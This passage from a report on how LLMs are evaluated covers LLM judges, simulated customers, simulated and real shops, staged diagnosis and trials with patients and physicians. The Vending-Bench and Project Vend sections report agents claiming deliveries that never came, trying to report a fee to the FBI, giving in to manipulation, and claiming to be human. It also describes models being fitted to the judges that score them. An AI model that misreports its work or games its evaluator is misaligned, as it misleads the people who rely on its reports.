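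Voters also tend to prefer long replies with headings and bullet points. The operators responded by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, to estimate how much of a model's success those differences explain and remove that part. This adjustment is an improvement, but it doesn't distinguish padded replies from those that are longer because they contain more useful information.

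### Automatic metrics and LLM judges

Researchers have long wanted a cheaper substitute for human judges. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or short phrases an output shares with a reference text written by a person. The output "no known allergies" gets little credit if the reference is "patient denies any drug reactions", despite the similar meaning. If the reference is "no known allergies", the output "known allergies" matches two of its three words but means the opposite.

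*Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 196 studies that applied language models to real patient records between January 2023 and November 2024. The studies used 35 automatic text metrics, and none had a strong correlation with human ratings. BLEU's correlation with the conciseness of clinical summaries was only 0.075. The highest correlation was 0.568, for a metric adapted to reports on PET scans, a type of medical imaging. That correlation is moderate, so the review's conclusion that no metric correlates with human evaluation is too strong. More worrying, only three of the 196 studies reported such a correlation, so most of these metrics remain unchecked for this use.

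An LLM judge can recognise that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers give the judge a prompt containing the output to be judged, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The prompt may ask for a score for one output, a choice between two or a ranking of several, often with an explanation. He and colleagues found 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, 26 of them from the first eight months of 2025. LLM judges appeal to researchers because human evaluation takes time, money and specialised knowledge. In a survey the paper cites, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly for these reasons.

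LLM judges have biases of their own. They may favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers often ask in both orders and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. They also tend to favour longer answers, and some favour answers that repeat themselves after reaching a conclusion. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, add that LLM judges tend to score text from their own family of models higher, and may penalise unusual but valid answers. A panel of different models helps with the family bias if the researcher leaves out any judge related to the model under test. It helps less with the penalty for unusual answers, because models trained on similar text may share biases. Artificial Analysis replaced its single judge with a panel of three for GDPval-AA v2.

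Researchers check a machine judge by having people rate a sample of the same outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (71%). The grader is much cheaper than experts, but the researchers do not consider it a full replacement for them. It also agreed less well with people when it judged the stronger OpenAI models, as one would expect if it favoured models related to it.

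Researchers often check only whether an LLM judge ranks models in the same order as human judges do. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which the rankings matched perfectly, but the correlation on individual outputs ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. This can happen because errors on individual outputs can cancel out in an average. A judge like that may be good enough for ranking models, but the hospital couldn't use it to decide which notes need correcting.

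### When the judge is also part of the system

A developer who knows that an LLM judge will score a model can use that judge during development, either to pick the highest-scoring of several generated answers or to train the model on its verdicts. The evaluation then becomes circular, because the final score partly measures how well the model has been fitted to the judge.

Dietz and colleagues showed that when search systems use an LLM judge to rank their results, that judge's ratings can give them much higher scores than human ratings do. They took systems that research groups had entered in a 2024 competition and re-sorted each system's results using relevance ratings from an LLM judge called Umbrela. They then scored the new results with both Umbrela's ratings and human ratings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's ratings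 but 0.68 to 0.72 by the human ones. The two sets of ratings also ranked 18% of pairs of systems in opposite order, more than twice the share before re-sorting.

Human assessors did judge the re-sorted results to be better, so Umbrela was a useful component, but it couldn't measure its own contribution. This was a deliberately extreme case, and a developer who relied less on a judge would presumably see less distortion. But circularity can also arise by accident, for example if a model's training data include text generated by the judge's model family.

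A second argument applies even when developers don't use the judge during development. If an LLM's verdicts define quality, a system better than the LLM will lose points wherever the two differ, so the judge's ability sets a ceiling on the scores. Human judges can impose a ceiling too, but they can often look things up, test an answer or be persuaded by a colleague. Researchers also tend to validate LLM judges on older systems, but they need verdicts on new ones, which may fail in unfamiliar ways.

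### Judging without using

Expert and LLM judges don't have to use the outputs they rate. A physician on a panel may prefer the fuller of two notes without ever having to find the allergy in it while the next patient waits. Judges also don't suffer the consequences if a confident report turns out to be wrong. The output they prefer may therefore not be the better one, for example when a polished layout hides a faulty sum, and even a good report isn't useful if it answers a question that nobody needed answered.

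A win rate also counts all losses equally, although one catastrophic error could outweigh many narrow wins for a user. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, the new graders thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

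GDPval's tasks leave out part of the job. Each request contains everything the model needs, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

Reviewing a model's output and redoing failed tasks also take time. Experts estimated that the 220 tasks took them an average of 404 minutes each, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But an expert needed about 109 minutes to review an output, and would have to do the task personally if the output wasn't good enough. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so the expected time per task was about 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 61% of 404 for redoing the task. The total is about 360 minutes, which makes an expert using GPT-5 1.12 times as fast as one working alone.

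On the same assumptions, a model that won 85% of comparisons would make the expert about 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never lost would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still have to review its work. These estimates may be too low, since experts would get quicker at reviewing and could often fix a product without starting again. But they also assume that the reviewer catches every serious mistake, and would be too high if some were missed.

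OpenAI's economists have since compared GDPval scores with how its business customers use its models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to show faster growth in the share of their requests that went to the company's strongest models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34. With so few departments, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship as well as with a fairly strong one. A department that sends a model more requests may also be getting more useful work from it, or may be repeating requests because the first answers were poor.

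## Can simulated users and workplaces replace real ones?

Simulations are closer to real use than judgment studies, because the model has to do a job in an imitation of the place where people would use it. Researchers use the term "simulation" for three designs, each of which imitates something different.

| Design | What is real | What is imitated | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | The tested model and its actions | The person it talks to, and usually the company's records | Whether it carried out the request |
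| Simulated workplace | The tested model's decisions over many steps | Customers, suppliers, money and the passing of time | The state of the business at the end |
| Staged cases | The people and models who work on the cases | The patient, the hospital and some of the test results | Correct diagnoses and estimated costs |

All three are much cheaper than a field experiment and put no customer or patient at risk. Their results carry over to real use only if the imitation behaves like the real thing in the ways that affect those results, and researchers have begun to check whether it does.

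### A customer played by a model

The benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench), published in 2024, tests agents that handle customer service by chat. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one airline task, an LLM plays a customer who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, based on a written description of the customer's goal and preferences. The agent receives the airline's rules and tools for reading and changing the booking database, but it has to find out from the customer what to do.

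When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one that the correct actions would have produced, and whether the agent's messages contain all the information the task calls for (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). The agent gets one point if it passes both checks and zero otherwise.

The benchmark therefore has an answer key, but its simulated customers may not behave like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, with the same agent (GPT-5.2) and scoring. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose LLMs that played customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

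Differences in how simulated and real customers write may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. Simulated customers often gave a name, an email address and an order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. They also used less accusing language. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

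Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers understated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overstated it on others. They ran an older agent, GPT-4o, five times on each shop task, with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five, which set the average with simulated customers at 50%. The average with participants in the United States was similar, at 45.2%, but the results at some levels were much further apart. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed three times out of five. Some of the first gap is probably luck, since an agent that completes a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Both figures are also imprecise because each is based on only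 three tasks.

An average over simulated customers also hides differences between real ones. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of requests from white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those from Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. Results also depend on which model simulates the customer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer instead of Sonnet 3.7, the same agent's success on all the shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. Readers of a leaderboard would take that gap for a difference between agents.

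The real participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues also disagreed with the τ-bench scoring. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored zero to be successful, and 33% of those that scored one to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. These disagreements don't prove the scoring wrong, because a customer may be content with an agent that broke the company's rules, but they do show that a τ-bench score is a poor guide to whether customers would be satisfied.

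Neither study used real customers. The participants were acting out requests they had been given and could misread them, whereas a real customer returning a parcel knows what is in it. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the person alone in 62.2% of them. The role-playing may have caused some of those errors. Records of actual shopping avoid this problem. Seshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, who compared simulated users' steps with those in real online shopping sessions and found substantial differences.

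Both studies also used a single agent for their main comparisons, so they don't show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, which is what most benchmark users want to know. Zhou and colleagues recommend first comparing agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. They warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, but simulated patients have also failed to predict how well real people do with a model's medical advice.

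### A simulated shop and a real one

In *Vending-Bench*, which the start-up Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets the prices. Another LLM writes the suppliers' replies, and formulas determine how much customers buy based on factors such as price and season. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some agents acted as if deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, and in one run Claude misidentified the daily fee as fraud and tried to report it to the FBI.

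That spring Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, June 2025). The shop had people to restock its shelves and customers who could write to the agent, and it lost money.

Several of the agent's worst mistakes came from dealing with customers. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and even free goods. It offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. After someone asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. None of these failures had a counterpart in the simulation, where customers were formulas that could not bargain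 or ask for anything. For about a day, the agent also claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie, which resembles the confusion in the simulated run that ended with the FBI.

This was not a controlled comparison, because the models differed, there was only one shop, and people who work at an AI company probably enjoy testing an AI shopkeeper more than most customers would. Still, no model could have shown the bargaining failures in the simulation. Andon Labs drew on the experience for *Vending-Bench 2* (November 2025), which added suppliers who try to cheat the agent and customers who demand refunds. Designers can add such problems once someone has encountered them, so the real shop was needed to find out what to simulate. In the shop's second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models with better tools mostly made a profit, but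 employees could still talk them into bad ideas.

### Doctors and models on staged cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which an LLM plays a panel of doctors with different roles, such as proposing diagnoses and challenging them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains the setup, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

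A second LLM, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what someone asks for. If a doctor orders a test that the file doesn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. A third LLM compares the final diagnosis with the published one. Its agreement with physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 on the system's diagnoses and 0.87 on the doctors' diagnoses.

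EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results from *Science*. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Physicians scored 14 points higher when they could use references, so the rules of the exercise strongly affect the gap between them and the system. Nori and colleagues had barred references in 2025 because participants might have found the published cases online. The system's lead is also smaller on the typical cases, at 33 points compared with 47 on the hard ones, but even a 33-point lead would be hard to attribute to the rules alone.

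The simulation leaves out much of a hospital, however. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, who in practice could ask a colleague or refer a hard case to a specialist. All the patients in the hard cases were ill, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

The gatekeeper also discloses information more readily than most real patients. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about this directly, and the gatekeeper confirmed it, though a real patient might have denied it. MAI-DxO then reached the right diagnosis at an estimated cost of $795. The same underlying model without the panel ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

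Nobody in a staged case receives treatment, so the study could not measure recovery. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients, instead of the gatekeeper, will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. But comparing assessments won't show whether patients do better when their doctors use the system.

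### Simulated participants in place of a trial

Some researchers hope to simulate the trial itself. Before giving the notes program to two hundred doctors, the hospital might ask an LLM how two hundred such doctors would respond, which might make the trial unnecessary.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether a GPT model could predict the results of 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. The model was given a description of each experiment without its results, along with three versions of each conclusion: the true one, its reverse and, usually, a statement that there was no relationship. It picked the true version for 78% of the 1,261 conclusions, compared with 33% expected from random guessing.

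This is less impressive than it sounds. Journals tend to publish experiments that found an effect, so someone who always ruled out "no relationship" and guessed the direction at random would probably be right nearly half the time. The experiments were published between 2000 and 2024, and some of the results may have been in the model's training data. The test also covered only the direction of an effect, and a hospital needs to know whether the notes program saves two minutes a day or thirty. The model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%, so asking it again would not reveal which predictions to distrust.

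A more serious problem is that LLMs can predict an effect where there is none. A method that finds an effect nearly everywhere will agree with most successful experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published studies in psychology and management, in which LLMs reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

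The most direct test so far, *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026), used two completed field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination. The experiments had randomly assigned treatments, such as information or cash, to villages in rural Ghana and individuals in Sweden, and official records showed who got vaccinated. The researchers split each experiment into a pilot sample of 20%, a second sample of 20%, and a held-out 60% whose results the models had to predict. For each participant, a model received a description of the setting, the person and the treatment, and returned a probability of vaccination. The researchers tested GPT-4o as released, and four open models both as released and after further training on related studies, the pilot sample, or both.

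Predictions made without the pilot were poor, with some vaccination rates off by as much as 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points in the held-out sample. The four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o's estimate of 4.2 was close, but the published result may have been in its training data.

Training the models on the pilot brought their predictions much closer to the truth, mainly because they reproduced the pilot's results, including its chance variation. The payment's effect in the Swedish pilot happened to be only 1.6 points, and the models trained on the pilot alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Across all five Swedish treatments, these models had a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 1.7 for using the pilot's own results as the forecast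 and 2.3 for assuming that no treatment would have any effect.

The models' typical error in Ghana was 6.1 to 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for a forecast of no effect. Chance variation in the held-out sample alone could produce an error of up to 14.3 points, so even a perfect forecast might have had errors this large. The models in this study were small or, like GPT-4o, more than two years old. The strongest models of late 2026 might predict better, but it would be difficult to tell from trials of this size.

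Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement with past studies is not enough to validate simulated participants, because a model may be biased in a way that appears only with the new question. They accept simulation for exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which design to test on people. For firm conclusions, they favour statistical calibration, which combines a model's predictions with responses from a sample of people in the same study.

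Suppose a model predicts a vaccination rate of 40% for a large group. Researchers know the real outcomes for a random sample of that group, in which the model predicts 42% and the true rate is 35%. The prediction is 7 points too high in the sample, so they subtract 7 points from the group's 40% to get a corrected estimate of 33%. This correction removes the model's bias, but it needs real outcomes, and the number of those outcomes limits how precise the estimate can be.

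How much this reduces the number of participants needed depends on how well the predictions match individual people's outcomes. If r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, even an unlimited supply of predictions can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most a fraction r². A correlation of 0.4 reduces it by at most 16%, which is equivalent to having 19% more participants. Halving the number of participants would require a correlation of about 0.7.

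In Sweden, Batistoni and colleagues found a gain in precision of up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 people to a sample of 1,657. The useful information came from the answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccination, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did nearly as well with those answers. In Ghana, where the models had no such answers, their predictions did not make the estimates more precise.

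## What changes when people use the model in a controlled experiment?

Researchers can recruit real people for a controlled experiment instead of imitating users. They give the participants set tasks, randomly assign some of them to use the model, and score what each person produces. The hospital might have sixty doctors write notes on the same recorded consultations, half of them with the notes program. A panel would then score the notes the doctors sign, so the scores would depend partly on whether the doctors corrected mistakes in the program's drafts.

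The score therefore measures the person and the model together. Researchers can compare it with the control group's score to see whether the model helps, and with the model's own score on the same tasks to see how much of the model's ability shows up in the finished work.

In a much-quoted early experiment in 2022, researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT asked 95 professional programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. About half, chosen at random, could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8%, with a very wide 95% interval of 21% to 89%. The researchers tested a tool that is now several generations old, and published the result in 2023. Everyone also started the same short task from scratch, so the result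 doesn't carry over to developers working on their own large projects.

### Medical advice for the public

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has no similar way to check the answer. Andrew Bean, who led the 2025 review of benchmark papers, also led the largest published experiment on using chatbots for medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had the symptoms described in a written scenario.

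Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, which they chose from a five-point scale running from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

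The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups chatted with an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which one. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action for each and named all the medical conditions they had considered relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

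When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, at 47% according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using an LLM (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). This interval treats all the answers as independent, although most participants gave two. Even if each person's two answers had always been both right or both wrong, the interval would have widened only to about 1.3 to 2.3.

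The models did less well at choosing a course of action, getting 56.3% right on their own. People using them got at most 44.2% right, and the control group did about as well. Guessing among the five options would get 20% right. With 600 answers in each group, a difference between two groups would have to be nearly 6 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

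The course of action matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, because it determines who treats them and how soon. On a website about the study, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The results support this claim for naming conditions but show no detectable difference for choosing where to seek care.

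### How the right answers went missing

The conversations show where the models' advantage disappeared.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right course of action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The first loss of information came before the models gave any advice. A model tested alone received the whole scenario, but in a conversation it had only what the participant typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that the first message contained only part of the necessary information in 16 of them. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones complained of pain without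 saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. One gave a participant part of an American phone number to call and, in the same conversation, recommended the Australian emergency number. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

In one example, two people described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in very similar words. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present the different answers as inconsistency in the model, but it may have responded correctly to the one detail that separated the two messages. It should still have asked the first person how the headache began, as a doctor would have.

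The second loss came after the models gave their advice. They mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but only about a third of the participants' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were on the list. Someone who copied the model's suggestions at random would have done almost as well, so participants could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. Two participants attributed their choice to the model's manner, and one of them said that it "seemed pretty confident".

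The scoring probably exaggerates the total loss. It didn't penalize wrong conditions, so a longer list was more likely to include a right one, and LLMs tend to write longer lists than the one or two conditions that most participants gave. The comparison between participants with and without an LLM has less of this problem, because people wrote both sets of answers.

### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

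Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used the models. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model answered the scenario correctly.

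For the second check, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people given the same scenario and model gave a mixture of answers.

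The researchers also tested whether simulated patients showed which scenarios people found difficult. They fitted a straight line predicting the human score on each scenario from the simulated one. A slope of 1 would mean that where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people did too. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, all three were slightly below zero. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the widest uncertainty range reaches no higher than about 0.6. The slopes for the course of action were bound to be low, since the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%. Even so, a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected people to succeed more often than they did and learned little about where they would struggle.

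### How far the result reaches

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, after developers had replaced all three models. They describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models can do, but say it is unclear whether better models will produce better results with real users. A model that asks good questions could reduce the first loss. The second loss depends on how clearly the model explains which of its suggestions matter, and a higher exam score doesn't guarantee a clear explanation.

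Researchers have since run similar tests on newer models without participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on how urgently a patient needs care. They were right 63.6% of the time in an exam-like format that constrained their answers and 70.1% of the time in a more natural one. Bean and colleagues also used multiple choice for the course of action, so their scores for the models alone may somewhat understate what the models could do. But even a fairer test of a model alone can't show what its users would decide.

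An earlier experiment suggests that getting full information to the model is not always enough to improve people's decisions. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, run in March 2024, in which 600 people in Germany read descriptions that real patients had written of their own symptoms. Participants chose a level of care, read ready-made advice and chose again. They did not have to type anything, so they could not leave out a symptom. Advice from ChatGPT left accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%. People can evidently benefit from a computer's advice, but Ada's advice may have been more accurate than ChatGPT's. The researchers chose Ada because it was among the best apps in earlier tests.

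Two trials address the remaining questions more directly. Syfrah (2025), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists one in China that enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compared people using the LLM DeepSeek with people using a search engine, but the entry gives no results. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a trial of 220 people that began in July 2026 at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan. One group gets an ordinary GPT-4o chat. The other gets a version instructed to ask about symptoms first and then list the possible conditions, how likely each one is and what to do. This design targets both losses that Bean and colleagues found. The trial should finish in July 2027, about three years after GPT-4o's release.

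The Lahore researchers also use a browser extension to block AI summaries in web searches. These summaries were uncommon when Bean and colleagues ran their study, so it mostly compared using an LLM with reading ordinary web pages. Someone who searches for symptoms today may well read an LLM's answer without opening a chatbot, so a control group told to do what they normally do would no longer be free of LLM use.

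Nobody in these experiments was ill. Participants in the Oxford study received £2.25, had no reason to be frightened, and could reread their symptoms on the screen. Real patients have to notice and describe their symptoms, which may be harder, but they can also answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of about 11,000 real health conversations with LLMs, found that users outside role-playing experiments may also leave out context without meaning to.

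Researchers have begun testing chatbots with real patients under supervision. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped the patients.

### Physicians diagnosing written cases

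Doctors might get more out of a model than the public does, because they know which symptoms matter and can recognise a poor suggestion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 50 physicians, run in December 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

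Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not measure why physicians failed to gain from the model. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

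A later paper, *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, examined physicians' chat logs from two randomised trials. Some physicians pasted in the entire case, some pasted parts or wrote a summary, and others typed short queries as if into a search engine. None of these approaches was linked to higher scores. Unlike the public, these physicians don't seem to have lost much by leaving out details of the case, and the problem may lie more in how they used the replies.

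The effect also depends on the kind of task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 physicians were given five cases and decided how to manage each patient. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. Many management decisions have several defensible answers, and a model may help by reminding a physician of options or things to check.

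The most recent randomised trial found a much larger benefit for diagnosis. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, June 2026) reported on 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, who diagnosed difficult cases and could list up to three possible diagnoses for each. The control group's lists included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time. The other group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Their final lists included the correct diagnosis 57.5% of the time, and GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

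The improvement since 2023 cannot all be credited to the newer model, because the studies also differed in design. Both groups of physicians in the GPT-4 trial had other reference sources, whereas the control group in this study had none. The kidney specialists also did not have to write a prompt, because everyone saw a prepared suggestion. They still ignored much of the good advice, correcting only 85 of the 178 initially wrong answers for which GPT-5 was right.

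The trial also shows why a control group is useful. Participants in the GPT-5 group were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw any suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the control group. The two groups may have differed by chance, or people who knew they would get help may have put less effort into their first answer. A researcher who had studied only the GPT-5 group would have reported a gain of 32 points instead of 20.

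Other trials that Bentegeac and colleagues cite also found benefits. In one, physicians scored 82% or 85% with an LLM, depending on how they worked with it, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%. In another, physicians in a lower-middle-income country took a course on using AI and then scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without. In most of these trials, physicians with an LLM did better than those without one but worse than the model alone. The comparison with the model alone favors the model, because a written case usually leads to a single diagnosis and contains findings that somebody has already collected and selected, which is much of a doctor's work in a clinic.

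A model can also lead a physician away from the right answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an LLM's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no control group, so part of the gain may be due to weak effort on the first attempt, as in the kidney trial. Across 736 decisions, physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

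The sources seemed to make bad advice more persuasive. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so someone already inclined to believe the LLM may have been more likely to see support for it. Showing the sources to only half of the physicians, chosen at random, would distinguish between the two explanations.

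## How do randomised experiments in real settings work, and what have they found?

The participants in those randomised experiments worked on set tasks, whereas people in a field experiment do their own jobs. The hospital would randomly choose which of its doctors use the notes program in their ordinary clinics.

Economists have run randomised experiments in real settings for decades, and researchers have recently used them to test whether programmers work faster with an LLM. In the best-known one, from early 2025, programmers worked more slowly with an LLM. A second version later that year was harder to carry out because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

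### Four types of experiment

The usual classification of experiments comes from economics. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, proposed six factors that determine how close an experiment is to real life, including who takes part, what they already know and what is at stake. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, organises the classification around three features: whether participants come from the group the question is about, whether they are in their natural setting, and whether they know researchers are studying them. Changing one feature at a time gives four types of experiment.

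| Type | Participants | Setting | Aware of the study? | Example with the notes program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Whoever is easy to recruit, often students | Contrived | Yes | Medical students write notes from recordings |
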